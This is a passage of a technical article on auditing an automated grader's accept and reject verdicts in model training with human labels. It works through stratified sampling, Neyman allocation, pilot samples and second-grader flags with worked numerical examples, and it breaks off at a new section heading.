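Every output needs a nonzero chance of being selected. If a training pipeline deletes rejected outputs, no weighting of the accepted ones can reveal how many correct outputs the grader rejected. Leaving out only some of the rejected outputs can also bias the estimates. Suppose an auditor of A skips the longest fifth of the rejected outputs because they take too long to read, and that these contain 400 of the 970 wrong rejections. Scaling up from the shorter outputs to all 97,000 would give about 710 wrong rejections and a recall of 79%. That recall is too high, but the auditor couldn't tell from the labels.

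A prostate cancer study seems to have had this problem. Researchers screened 6,691 men with a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), and 705 had a biopsy. Cronin and Vickers infer from the published results that the study found no cancers among men under 60 with PSA levels below 0.9, a group they put at about 2,300 men. They estimate that well over 100 of those men had cancer, based on a different trial that took biopsies regardless of PSA level. They advise against calculating corrected figures for any PSA range in which nobody had a biopsy.

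The chance of selection must also depend only on things the auditor has recorded. The basic Begg–Greenes method assumes that only the test result affected who was examined. Suppose that in the clinic example, the 40 patients with normal scans who had biopsies were chosen because they had symptoms, and that only 5% of the other 360 had cancer instead of 12.5%. The scan would then have missed 23 cancers instead of 50, and its true recall would be 74%. The uncorrected figure of 91% would be too high, and the corrected figure of 57% too low.

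If the clinic had recorded symptoms, it could have treated each combination of scan result and symptoms as a separate group, as long as some patients in every group had biopsies. The same applies to an auditor who picks rejected outputs that look suspicious, or whose labellers skip the difficult ones. Auditors can avoid most of this by using a random number generator to select outputs within each group, then labelling every one selected.

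## How should labels be divided between accepted and rejected outputs?

Weights keep the estimates unbiased at any sampling rates, so an auditor can choose the rates that give the smallest errors. The classic method is Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. It minimises the variance of an estimated total, such as the number of correct outputs.

### Neyman allocation

Let S be the standard deviation of the gold labels within a group. It is √(p(1 − p)) for accepted outputs and √(q(1 − q)) for rejected ones. The estimated number of correct outputs then has

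variance = (N1·S1)²/n1 + (N0·S0)²/n0

In a group with n labels, one more label lowers that group's term by (N·S)²/(n(n + 1)), or roughly (N·S/n)². If the saving is larger in one group than in the other, moving a label there reduces the variance. At the best division the two savings are equal, so N·S/n is the same in both groups and

n1 : n0 = N1·S1 : N0·S0

Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) prove in *TS-Neyman* that always giving the next label to the group with the largest saving produces the best whole-number division for any total number of labels.

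In example A, S is 0.30 for accepted outputs and 0.10 for rejected ones. Multiplying each S by its group's size gives 900 and about 9,650, so 500 labels should be split in that ratio, with 43 for accepted outputs and 457 for rejected ones. The estimated number of correct outputs then has a standard error of about 470, compared with 500 when labels are split in proportion to group size and 610 when they are split equally.

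When some labels take more time or money than others, the auditor should choose the sample sizes so that one more label in either group would reduce the variance by the same amount per unit of time or money. This makes n proportional to N·S/√c, where c is the time or money each label takes. Suppose an accepted output in A takes 5 minutes to judge, but a rejected one takes 20 because the labeller has to decide whether an unusual answer is right. Since rejected outputs take four times as long, the auditor should label half as many of them for each accepted output, which raises the accepted share of the labels from 9% to 16%.

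### The best division depends on the rate

Recall needs a different division. The variance of its log-odds, (1 − p)/(n1·p) + (1 − q)/(n0·q), again has the form of a constant over n1 plus a constant over n0. The same argument makes each group's labels proportional to the square root of its constant:

for recall, n1 : n0 = √((1 − p)/p) : √((1 − q)/q)

for the false-positive rate, n1 : n0 = √(p/(1 − p)) : √(q/(1 − q))

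The recall rule doesn't depend on the group sizes, because N1/N0 only adds a known constant to the log-odds. In A, the rule puts 3% of the labels on accepted outputs, which happens to match the pass rate. If the grader accepted 20% of outputs with the same p and q, the rule would still put 3% of the labels on accepted outputs.

The general rule for other targets is to make each group's number of labels proportional to S multiplied by the target's slope, which is how much the target changes when that group's rate (p or q) changes slightly. The table applies this rule to 500 labels.

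| Target | A: accepted / rejected | B: accepted / rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Number of correct outputs, or overall accuracy | 43 / 457 | 459 / 41 |
| Recall | 16 / 484 | 33 / 467 |
| False-positive rate | 484 / 16 | 467 / 33 |
| Youden's J | 18 / 482 | 464 / 36 |
| Precision alone | 500 / 0 | 500 / 0 |
| False omission rate alone | 0 / 500 | 0 / 500 |

The share of labels that should go to accepted outputs when estimating recall is the share that should go to rejected outputs when estimating the false-positive rate, because the square roots in one rule are the reciprocals of those in the other. An equal split therefore raises both standard errors above their minimums by the same percentage, which is 37% in A. That increase matters for recall, where the minimum is 8.9 points, but hardly for the false-positive rate, where it is 0.04 points. The best division for J is close to the best division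 for whichever rate is harder to estimate, which is recall in A and the false-positive rate in B.

### A compromise costs little

Most auditors want several rates from one audit. Fortunately, a division can be some way off the best one without doing much harm. Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, gives a formula for the loss in experiments that divide people between treatment and control, where the variance has the same form. If f is the share of labels that goes to accepted outputs and f* is the best share, then

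relative increase in variance = (f − f*)² / (f(1 − f))

For recall in A, f* is 3.2%. Raising f to 10% adds 5% to the variance, and raising it to 20% adds 18%. The increase becomes severe when f is far from f* and close to 0 or 1, where the denominator is tiny.

The next table shows what this means for A, with standard errors in percentage points.

| Accepted / rejected | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
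|---|---|---|---|
| 15 / 485 (uniform) | 7.7 | 8.9 | 0.24 |
| 50 / 450 | 4.2 | 9.2 | 0.13 |
| 100 / 400 | 3.0 | 9.7 | 0.09 |
| 116 / 384 | 2.8 | 9.9 | 0.09 |
| 200 / 300 | 2.1 | 11.2 | 0.07 |
| 250 / 250 (equal) | 1.9 | 12.2 | 0.06 |

Moving from the uniform audit to one with 100 accepted and 400 rejected outputs cuts the error in precision by more than half and adds only 0.8 points to the error in recall. Labeling more than about 200 accepted outputs is a bad trade, because each further reduction of 0.1 points in the error in precision adds several tenths of a point to the error in recall.

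The 116/384 split minimises the sum of the relative variances of the two error counts, wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. These variances are p/((1 − p)n1) and (1 − q)/(q·n0), or 9/n1 and 99/n0 in A, so the labels should be divided in the ratio √9 : √99. As a percentage of the count itself, the standard error for wrong acceptances falls from 77% in the uniform audit to 28%, while the standard error for wrong rejections rises from 45% to 51%. When errors are rare in both groups, a group whose errors are ten times rarer should get about three times as many labels.

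In B, the same rule assigns 389 labels to accepted outputs and 111 to rejected ones. The standard error of the false omission rate falls from 10.3 points to 3.8, while the standard error of the false-positive rate rises only from 8.5 to 8.9.

### The Yahoo Mail calculations

Shang and colleagues worked through this problem for classifiers that sort emails at Yahoo Mail into categories such as travel or finance. They wanted to check each classifier every few weeks, with margins of error of at most 5 points for both precision and recall. (A margin is half the width of a 95% interval, or about twice the standard error.)

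In a mocked-up example, a uniform audit covered 5,000 emails. The classifier flagged 160, of which 138 belonged in the category, and left 4,840 unflagged, of which 108 belonged. Precision was 86.3% with a margin of error of 5.3 points, and recall was 56.1% with a margin of 6.2 points, so both missed the target.

The remedy they propose is to sample flagged emails at a higher rate than unflagged ones. They prove that the variance of recall is smallest when the ratio of the two rates is

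best oversampling ratio = (N0/N1) · √( (q/(1 − q)) / (p/(1 − p)) )

This restates the recall rule above relative to a uniform sample. Here it gives 1.82, or about 284 flagged and 4,716 unflagged emails.

However, oversampling explains very little of the apparent improvement in recall. The margin of 6.2 was calculated without the known number of flagged emails, which Shang and colleagues include in their formula for oversampled audits. That formula gives a margin of 4.8 for the original uniform audit, which is already within the target. The table shows the margins it gives for other ratios, in percentage points.

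| Oversampling ratio | Flagged / unflagged | Precision margin | Recall margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (uniform) | 160 / 4,840 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| 1.82 | 284 / 4,716 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 709 / 4,291 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 1,242 / 3,758 | 1.9 | 5.2 |

Raising the ratio from 1 to 5 halves the precision margin and barely changes the recall margin. In Shang and colleagues' plots, the recall curve is also flat around its minimum, and they recommend oversampling in general because it helps precision a lot and hurts recall very little.

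To find the smallest audit that meets both targets, they calculate how many labels are needed to meet the recall target at the best ratio, then add flagged emails if the audit still misses the precision target. If the formula gives a ratio below 1, they use 1. The last column of the next table shows how many labels a uniform sample would need, calculated with their formulas.

| Share flagged | Precision / recall | Flagged | Unflagged | Total | Uniform sample |
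|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4% | 79% / 67% | 307 | 4,410 | 4,717 | about 5,800 |
| 3.2% | 86% / 56% | 265 | 4,340 | 4,605 | about 5,800 |
| 31.4% | 90% / 66% | 141 | 306 | 447 | 447 |

Oversampling saves about a fifth of the labels for the two rare categories, almost entirely because a uniform sample would need many more emails to include enough flagged ones to estimate precision. The remaining 4,600 or so labels are needed to estimate recall, because missed emails are scarce. In A, margins of 5 points would take about 6,100 labels, 5,900 of them on rejected outputs.

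Shang and colleagues also simulated audits to check how often their 95% intervals contain the true value. They flagged about 1% or 5% of items, set precision to 90% and recall to 70% or 90%, and oversampled by factors of 1, 2 and 5, with 1,000 simulated audits per setting. Across four ways of calculating the intervals, coverage ranged from 92.7% to 96.2%. One of the weakest results came from uniform samples with about 100 flagged items, about 10 of them wrong. These audits had 5,000 or 10,000 labels each, so the same coverage can't be assumed for an audit of 500, which in A would contain only four or five wrong rejections.

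### When p and q are unknown

All these rules use p and q, which the auditor is trying to estimate. The auditor can label a small pilot sample and use its estimates of p and q in the rule, but this can fail badly when errors are rare.

Suppose an auditor of A labels 20 accepted and 20 rejected outputs as a pilot. In 72% of such pilots, the auditor will find at least one wrong acceptance but no wrong rejections. The estimates of q and of the standard deviation among rejected outputs are then both zero, so Neyman allocation for the number of correct outputs would put all 460 remaining labels on accepted outputs, although rejected ones cause nearly all the uncertainty. The standard error would be about 2,160 instead of 470.

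The recall rule fails in the opposite direction. When q is estimated as zero, √((1 − q)/q) is infinite, so all the remaining labels go to rejected outputs. In A, that is close to the right allocation for recall, but it leaves only 20 labels for estimating precision.

*On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) studies the plug-in method for experiments with a treatment and a control group. Compared with an equal split, a perfect Neyman allocation can at best halve the variance, but plugging in estimates from a small pilot can raise it without limit. The plug-in method does worst when the two groups have similar standard deviations or when the outcomes have high kurtosis, meaning that rare, extreme values account for much of the variance. A yes-or-no outcome that occurs 1% of the time, like a wrong rejection in A, has a kurtosis of 98, compared with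 3 for a normal distribution.

A simple fix is to smooth the estimated rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) do this in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* when they use a pilot to divide human labels. For x successes in m trials, they estimate the rate as (x + 1)/(m + 2) instead of x/m, so no estimate is exactly 0% or 100%. Their method divides labels between correct and incorrect outputs, which an auditor working from a grader's log can't do in advance, but the smoothing works just as well when labels are divided between accepted and rejected outputs.

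If the pilot in A finds 18 correct outputs among the 20 accepted and none among the 20 rejected, the smoothed rates are 86% and 4.5%. The second is more than four times the true rate. Even so, Neyman allocation with these rates gives 24 accepted and 476 rejected outputs, and the standard error is only 1.5% above the minimum. For recall, the same rates give 40 accepted and 460 rejected outputs, and the standard error is 9.1 points instead of 8.9.

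Yamin proposes a more cautious rule, which puts the midpoint of a confidence interval for each group's standard deviation into Neyman's formula. With exact 95% intervals for the two rates, the same pilot leads to 23 accepted and 477 rejected outputs, almost the same split as smoothing gives. In simulations based on four field experiments, with pilots of 30 people, the plug-in method's average loss was infinite in six of nine settings because some pilots led it to leave a group empty. The cautious rule's average loss was never more than 0.09 percentage points above that of an equal split.

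An equal split is a sensible starting point in those experiments because both groups matter equally. In an audit, one group can be 32 times as large as the other. If an auditor wants to estimate the number of correct outputs and knows nothing about p and q, they have no reason to assume that the groups' standard deviations differ, so the neutral choice is to divide labels in proportion to group size.

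Auditors can also set a floor, a minimum number of labels for each group. Yamin objects that a high floor prevents good allocations even after an informative pilot, while a low one still allows large losses. This objection is weaker in an audit, because a floor also protects the estimates of the other rates. In A, a floor of 50 labels raises the standard error of recall by 0.3 points and lowers the standard error of precision by 3.5 points.

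Yamin shows that a pilot of about n^(2/3) labels, divided equally between the two groups and followed by the cautious rule, comes within a constant factor of the best worst-case result. For 500 labels, the pilot would use about 63, or 31 or 32 per group. Almost three quarters of such pilots in A would find no wrong rejections. A pilot this small can't measure q, but it can show that q is probably low, which is enough to choose a reasonable division. The pilot's labels also count towards the final estimates if the auditor drew them at random within each group.

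Earlier audits can serve the same purpose as a pilot. A version of Shang and colleagues' theorem starts from a classifier's test results before launch, and it gives ratios of 1.821 to 1.823 for the example above. The agreement is little evidence about small pilots, because even the weakest prior was equivalent to about 500 flagged and 15,000 unflagged emails. But it does suggest that an auditor who checks a grader repeatedly during training can start from the last set of results, allowing for some drift.

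### Reallocating as labels arrive

An auditor can update the division as labels come in instead of fixing it after one pilot. Kumar and Raj compared the two approaches for estimating a classifier's accuracy, with up to ten strata based on the classifier's confidence. With a single pilot, the best pilot size depended on the budget. When labels were few, the variance fell as the pilot grew from 5 to 10 labels per stratum but rose again at 20, because too few labels remained to allocate. Updating the division in small steps gave lower variance whatever the size of the initial pilot.

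Neyman allocation's gains over simpler divisions varied by dataset. On one collection of news articles, reducing the average error in estimated accuracy to 1 point took 284 labels with random sampling, 218 when labels were divided in proportion to stratum size, and 118 when every stratum got the same number. Neyman allocation needed barely fewer than 118. On another dataset, Neyman allocation with a single pilot needed 23% fewer labels than random sampling. Dividing labels equally among strata needed 16% fewer with the best way of forming strata, but increased the variance with most of the other ways.

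Theory suggests that learning the variances during the audit, instead of knowing them in advance, adds little error when the audit is large. *Near Optimal Stratified Sampling* (2019) analyses two methods. One estimates the variances in an initial exploration phase and then fixes the division. The other updates the division continuously using upper confidence bounds, the highest variances that are still plausible given the labels so far. With n labels, the variance of the final estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but for both methods its excess over the ideal division shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n², ignoring a logarithmic factor. The paper proves that no method can do much better.

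The method of Morikawa and colleagues allocates labels one at a time. It keeps a probability distribution for each stratum's variance, starting from at least two labels per stratum. Before each new label, it draws one variance from each distribution, calculates the saving (N·S)²/(n(n + 1)) for each stratum, and picks the stratum with the largest. A stratum with few labels has a wide distribution, so some draws will be high and lead to more labels there, even if the first few showed no errors.

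In a simulation with yes-or-no errors, the method's efficiency stayed within about 15% of that achieved by an allocation based on the true variances. On real online comments in five confidence groups, it stayed within about 8% and had 7–14% less squared error than equal allocation. Methods that relied directly on estimates from sparse pilot samples sometimes did more than ten times worse.

Bennett and Carvalho (2010), in *Online Stratified Sampling*, developed an algorithm that adjusts the division of labels among strata towards the optimum as labels arrive. It needed about 20% fewer labels on average to estimate precision with the same confidence. Precision depends only on accepted outputs, so the saving comes from strata within that group. It doesn't show how much an auditor would gain by dividing labels between accepted and rejected outputs.

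Adaptive sampling can also help when the grader gives scores and nobody has chosen a cut-off yet. *Adaptive Stratified Sampling for Precision-Recall Estimation* (Sabharwal and Xue, 2018) estimates precision at every possible cut-off in a ranked list. Its algorithm, AdaStrat, labels the top of the list, estimates precision for the whole list, and calculates the highest and lowest curves that could connect the two. Wherever the gap between those curves is too wide, it estimates precision at a point in between and repeats the process. The method assumes that precision broadly falls further down the list.

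On 3.5 million machine-generated paraphrase pairs, AdaStrat estimated precision at 18 different points, while earlier methods did so at 234. The saving in labels was proportionally smaller. Sabharwal and Xue report about 24,000 labels for AdaStrat, 54,000 for an earlier stratified method and 284,000 for random sampling.

### Are the variances too poorly known?

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, reject Neyman allocation for monitoring deployed classifiers as "generally infeasible in practice" because estimating the variance in each stratum would itself take many labels. They instead divide labels in proportion to stratum size and sample likely errors more heavily within each stratum. Their method is intended for teams that send out one batch for labelling and can't adjust it afterwards, which rules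 out a pilot within the same audit.

Their experiments only partly support the objection. With 50 labels from a breast cancer dataset, an adaptive method that learns how to divide labels among strata was 1.48 times as efficient as random sampling, compared with 1.24 times for proportional allocation. On images of handwritten digits, the adaptive method's relative efficiency was 1.02 with 100 labels and 1.07 with 1,400, compared with 0.95 and 0.99 for proportional allocation, but these differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

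The objection is strongest when there are many strata. A pilot of 20 labels in each of 12 strata would use 240 of 500 labels. When the only strata are accepted and rejected outputs, the auditor needs just two rates, and rough guesses are enough. Suppose an auditor of A guesses that p is 80% and q is 3%, which makes both error rates two to three times too high. Neyman allocation then assigns 34 labels to accepted outputs and 466 to rejected ones, and the standard error of the estimated number of correct outputs is less than 1% above its minimum.

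A much worse guess can still increase the variance substantially. If the auditor used B's rates of 98% and 20% for A, the formula would allocate only 5 labels to accepted outputs, and the variance would be about 50% above the minimum. A floor of 50 labels per group would reduce that excess to less than 1%.

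## Which further strata help to find the errors?

In example A, the recall estimate has a standard error of 8.9 points even with the best division of 500 labels between accepted and rejected outputs. All 97,000 rejected outputs have the same verdict, so the verdict can't show which 970 of them are correct. To reduce the error, the auditor needs another fact about each output, known before labelling, that separates the rejected outputs likely to be correct from the rest.

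Any such fact can divide the rejected outputs into further strata, and the stratified estimator stays the same. Under Neyman allocation, which gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size N times its standard deviation S, the variance formula simplifies to

variance of the estimated number of correct outputs = (sum of N·S over the strata)² / n

Splitting a group never raises this sum, but lowers it only if the new strata have different shares of correct outputs. The usefulness of a proposed stratum therefore depends on how much its error rate differs from that of its neighbours.

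### Task type and leaky tests

The simplest strata are based on the prompts. A training set usually records whether a task is mathematics, science or programming, and graders can perform very differently across these types. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based graders have an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93 on mathematics but 0.35 to 0.58 on general science questions.

Auditors can also group tasks by how reliable their tests seem to be. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small model on 250 short Python exercises, each with about three tests. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the model and ran them against the original tests and a set of roughly a hundred extra ones. Each exercise's leakiness score was the share of programs passing the original tests that failed the extra ones. This check flagged 77 exercises without using human labels.

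During training, 45.9% of the rewarded outputs on flagged exercises failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173 exercises. Two other model families showed gaps of 45.6 and 34.4 percentage points. Overall, about 15% of rewarded outputs failed the extra tests, which would be consistent with about 30% of rewarded outputs coming from flagged exercises. With those figures, stratifying by the flag would halve the variance of a precision estimate.

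That calculation assumes the extra tests are always right, but Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded outputs that failed them and found that only 47.6% were definitely wrong programs. In many of the other cases, the extra test was at fault. Human gold labels would therefore probably show a smaller but still useful gap between the two groups.

Some unflagged exercises weren't safe either. In each model family, more than half of the rewarded outputs for one exercise with a leakiness score of zero later failed the extra tests. Those zero scores were based on one, four and one passing programs, too few to show much.

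### Answer form

Rule-based graders often make errors because of how an answer is written. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured this without human labels by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Any rejection of these rewrites must be wrong. Xin tested four mathematics graders on 43 kinds of rewrite, including some that did change the meaning, and collected 307,420 verdicts.

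Strata that work well for one grader may be useless for another. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the wrong rejections by the default configuration of the Math-Verify library. This grader rejected 37.2% of rewrites in that category, 37.5% of rewritten sets, and none of 2,062 unreduced fractions. A simpler grader that compares cleaned-up text rejected only 4.4% of whitespace and punctuation rewrites but 35.1% of rewritten square roots, which Math-Verify's default configuration almost never rejected.

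Wrong acceptances can also depend on the answer's form. A third grader accepted any number within 0.01% of the reference. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every such answer when the reference was 10,000 or more. Its overall error rate on these answers was 16.0%, which describes neither group. An auditor who split accepted outputs by the size of the reference answer would need only a few labels on each side to find this.

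The same grader also crashed or timed out on 12.7% of the harmless rewrites and judged the rest correctly. If the training code counts these failures as rejections, all the wrong rejections of harmless rewrites fall in one stratum, which the error log already identifies.

A short script can sort outputs by whether the answer ends in punctuation, contains set brackets or a root, or triggered an error message. Xin's rates can help auditors choose which forms to separate, but they can't be used as estimates for a training run, because a real model doesn't produce each kind of rewrite equally often.

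### Difficulty

The share of a prompt's outputs that the grader accepts, which can be computed from the grader's log, is also a rough measure of the prompt's difficulty. *Variation in Verification* measured difficulty more carefully, as the average success rate of 15 models with 64 attempts each, and checked that its main findings also held with an estimate of difficulty that needs no reference answers.

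Gupta and Joshi report that, in a study of language models that grade without a reference answer, the grader wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct outputs in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. One cause is that such graders often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they reject a correct output when their own solution is wrong. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrong rejections involved a mistake of this kind.

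Stratifying the rejected outputs helps if the false omission rate, the share of rejected outputs that are correct, differs between strata. The gap of 49.0% against 0.6% does not guarantee this, because both figures are shares of the correct outputs, and the false omission rate also depends on how many outputs are correct to begin with. Suppose that 5% of outputs are correct on the hardest prompts and 95% on the easiest, and that the grader rejects 70% of incorrect outputs in both groups. The table shows what happens to 1,000 outputs from each group.

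| | Hardest prompts | Easiest prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 50 | 950 |
| Wrong rejections | 24.5 | 5.7 |
| All rejections | 689.5 | 40.7 |
| False omission rate | 3.6% | 14.0% |
| Wrong acceptances | 285 | 15 |
| Share of accepted outputs that are incorrect | 91.8% | 1.6% |

The grader hardly ever rejects a correct output on the easy prompts, but the false omission rate is higher there because so few of the outputs are wrong. Most wrong rejections are on hard prompts, but so are nearly all the rejected outputs. Splitting the rejected outputs by difficulty would reduce the variance of the estimated number of wrong rejections by only about 5%, whereas splitting the accepted outputs would reduce the variance of the estimated number of wrong acceptances to a seventh.

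An early audit found a similar pattern among accepted outputs. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) describes a manual check of the reasoning in mathematics solutions whose final answer was right. The share with faulty reasoning ranged from under 5% at the easiest of five difficulty levels to 30% at the hardest. Weighting each level by its number of right answers gave an overall share of 8%, compared with 11% to 13% for a plain average, because the model had fewer right answers at the hard levels.

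Pass rates can also reveal prompts on which the grader keeps making the same mistake. Xu and colleagues found about 87,000 wrong rejections across 40,000 prompts, or roughly 2.2 per affected prompt. Prompts in that analysis averaged only about 2.4 rejected outputs, so if one rejection on a prompt was wrong, most of the others probably were too. A prompt with no accepted outputs may be too hard for the model, or it may have a faulty reference answer, and the pass rate alone can't distinguish these cases.

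### Disagreement with a second grader

The most direct way to find likely errors is to run a second automated grader on every output and flag those where the two verdicts differ. The second verdict only sorts outputs into strata, and people still provide the gold labels.

Suppose that in A a second grader accepts 4,000 of the 97,000 rejected outputs, and that 800 of these are correct. That leaves 170 correct outputs among the 93,000 that both graders reject. The share of correct outputs is then 20% in the stratum the second grader accepts and 0.18% in the stratum it rejects, a ratio of more than 100. This makes the second grader useful for stratifying, even though it is wrong about four out of five of the outputs it accepts here and would be a poor replacement for the first.

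The standard deviations are 0.40 for the flagged stratum and 0.043 for the unflagged one. Multiplying them by the stratum sizes gives 1,600 and about 3,970, a sum of 5,570. Without the flag, N·S for the rejected outputs was about 9,650. The square of the ratio between 9,650 and 5,570 is 3.0, so with the same number of labels, the variance of the estimated number of wrong rejections falls to a third.

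In an audit of 100 accepted and 400 rejected outputs, stratifying by the flag reduces the standard error of recall from 9.7 points to 5.6. Without the flag, the auditor would need about 1,200 labels on rejected outputs to reach the same standard error. The next table compares ways of dividing the 400 labels.

| Division of 400 labels on rejected outputs | Flagged / unflagged | Wrong rejections found, on average | Standard error of recall |
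|---|---|---|---|
| No flag | – | 4 | 9.7 |
| In proportion to size | 16 / 384 | 4 | 8.9 |
| Equal | 200 / 200 | 40 | 6.1 |
| Neyman | 115 / 285 | 24 | 5.6 |

Dividing the outputs into flagged and unflagged strata reduces the error by less than a point if the auditor labels both at the same rate. Nearly all the benefit comes from labelling flagged outputs about nine times as often as unflagged ones.

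The benefit also depends heavily on how many wrong rejections the second grader misses. If it flagged 4,000 outputs but caught only half of the 970 wrong rejections, the variance would fall by only about a third, whereas if it caught 920, the variance would fall to a sixth. False alarms matter much less. A second grader that flagged 12,000 outputs and caught 900 wrong rejections would do as well as the one in the example, so it makes sense to set the second grader to be lenient.

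The second grader should also make different mistakes from the first. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language models, used as judges, made such similar errors that their combined votes were equivalent to about two independent ones. A language model therefore pairs well with a rule-based grader, though even small differences between graders can help. Xin found that two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of the harmless rewrites, and each disagreement exposed a wrong rejection.

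In B, the scarce errors are among the accepted outputs, so the auditor would flag accepted outputs that the second grader rejects. Suppose 5,000 of the 97,000 accepted outputs are flagged, and these include 1,500 of the 1,940 incorrect ones. With 389 labels on accepted outputs and 111 on rejected ones, the standard error of the false-positive rate would fall from 8.9 percentage points to 5.7.

### Why the unflagged outputs still need labels

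Neyman allocation puts 285 of A's labels for rejected outputs, or 71%, in the unflagged stratum, where the auditor can expect to find an average of only 0.5 wrong rejections per audit. About six audits in ten will find none there, but that doesn't mean the labels were wasted.

If the auditor puts all 400 labels on flagged outputs and assumes that none of the rest are correct, the audit will estimate about 800 wrong rejections instead of 970, and a recall of 77.1% instead of 73.6%. Labeling more flagged outputs won't correct this. The calculated standard error will be only 1.9 points, but barely more than half of the 95% intervals will contain the true recall.

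In this example, however, leaving out the unflagged stratum would usually bring the estimate closer to the truth. The bias of 3.5 points and the standard error of 1.9 points combine to give a typical error of about 4.0 points, compared with 5.6 points for the unbiased audit.

But this is only because the second grader catches 82% of the wrong rejections, which the auditor can't know without labelling unflagged outputs. If it caught only half, the same shortcut would give a recall of 84.8%, which is 11 points too high, and the auditor couldn't detect the error from the labels. An auditor with strong evidence from earlier audits that the second grader misses very little could reasonably move some labels out of the unflagged stratum. An auditor who leaves the stratum out completely should report the result as an upper limit on recall.

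### How many strata?

If a second grader gives scores instead of a yes or no, its scores can be used to divide the outputs into many strata. Gray and colleagues simulated audits of the central bank's wage classifier. Taking 60 labels from each of ten score bands, instead of 600 at random, cut the standard deviation of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014. A random sample would need about 3,500 labels to match that.

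The uncertainty in the precision estimate fell much less, from 0.045 to 0.036. Precision depends only on paragraphs above the cut-off, and the new design labelled 60 of these instead of about 42, which is enough to explain the improvement.

The result for recall depends on low-scoring paragraphs almost never being about wages. The lowest band held about 70% of the 400,000 simulated paragraphs but received only 60 labels, so each label there stood for nearly 4,700 paragraphs. A single paragraph about wages among those 60 would lower the estimated recall from 95% to about 81%. When Gray and colleagues audited the real classifier with 600 human-labelled paragraphs, its recall on wages or labour was 73%, so it missed far more than the simulated one. The gain in precision may well have been smaller on real data than in the simulation.

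Wei and colleagues tested the number of strata more systematically. They estimated how many toxic comments a keyword filter had missed, using a language model's scores to form the strata and a pilot sample to divide the labels among them. Compared with random sampling, the best designs needed about half as many labels, and the worst did no better. More strata always helped if the auditor knew each stratum's true standard deviation, but in practice too many strata wasted labels on the pilot. When toxic comments were rarer, extra strata stopped helping because each had too few pilot labels to estimate its standard deviation.

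They recommend dividing the outputs into strata of equal size rather than equal score ranges. That suited their data, where 4.1% of unfiltered comments were toxic, but it can be too coarse when errors are rarer. In A, the top tenth of the rejected outputs would mix the 4,000 flagged outputs with 5,700 others, and the variance would fall 2.3-fold instead of threefold. A narrower top stratum would avoid this.

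Further splits soon add little precision. Suppose the auditor of A could divide the 93,000 unflagged outputs into two halves, one containing 150 of the remaining wrong rejections and the other 20. Even this strong separation would lower the variance by only another 13%. The auditor also couldn't confirm it from the audit, because the sample from all the unflagged outputs would contain only 0.5 wrong rejections on average. For a budget of a few hundred labels, two or three strata within each verdict are probably enough, unless earlier audits give good estimates of the error rates.

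Combining several criteria multiplies the number of strata. Five task types, two verdicts and a flag make 20 strata, so a budget of 500 labels allows 25 per stratum. One label per stratum is enough for an unbiased estimate, but estimating the variance within a stratum takes at least two, and far more where errors are rare. Choi and colleagues merged neighbouring strata until each contained at least 25 outputs, then guaranteed each at least one label. An auditor should do any merging before drawing the sample, since a stratum with no labels has no estimate to scale up.

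### One overall estimate or one per task type?

Engineers often need to know which kind of task the grader gets wrong, but dividing the labels to suit the overall estimate can leave small task types with almost none. Suppose an auditor has 500 labels for accepted outputs from five task types, which make up 60%, 20%, 10%, 8% and 2% of those outputs, and that precision is 90% in each. The table gives the standard errors of precision, in percentage points, for three ways of dividing the labels.

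| Labels in proportion to | Labels for smallest type | Overall | Largest type | Smallest type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 10 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 9.5 |
| Square root of size | 36 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| Equal numbers | 100 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Using the square root of size is a good compromise here because it almost halves the error for the smallest type and adds little to the overall error.

Recall is much harder to estimate for each task type than for the whole population. If A's outputs came from five equally large and otherwise identical task types, the second grader's flag would reduce the overall standard error to 5.6 points, but each type's own recall, estimated from a fifth of the labels, would have a standard error of about 12.6 points. Reducing that to 5.6 points for every type would take five times as many labels. With 500 labels, it may be better to estimate recall only for the whole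 population and for one task type of particular concern.

### When the strata are poor

Poor strata make an audit less efficient but don't bias it. Choi and colleagues formed their strata from models' stated confidence, which was often far too high. On one benchmark, a model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 59.6 points. Even so, the accuracy estimates had almost no bias in simulated audits of GPT-5.5 that used such strata.

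Stratifying can make the estimate substantially less precise if the auditor trusts the strata too much. Suppose the second grader in A flags 4,000 rejected outputs at random, so that only about 40 of them are correct. If the auditor expects the flag to be informative and labels 115 flagged and 285 unflagged outputs, the standard error for recall will be 11.0 points, compared with 9.7 without strata. An equal split would raise it to 13.1. A small pilot protects against this, because if 20% of the outputs in a stratum were correct, a sample of 20 would contain no correct outputs only about 1% of the time.

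Bias enters if the auditor changes the strata after seeing gold labels, for example by moving an output into the flagged stratum because it turned out to be correct. It can also enter by accident when the second grader is a language model whose verdicts may change between runs. The auditor should run it once on all the outputs, save the flags, and use those flags both to draw the sample and to calculate the weights.

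## When should outputs be drawn in proportion to a score instead of from strata?

Stratifying by a second grader's yes-or-no flag cut the standard error of recall in example A from 9.7 points to 5.6. But it gives all 4,000 flagged outputs the same chance of being drawn, even though some are much more likely to be correct than others. Many second graders return a score instead of a flag, and importance sampling can use that score to set each output's chance of being drawn.

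### Draw probabilities and weights

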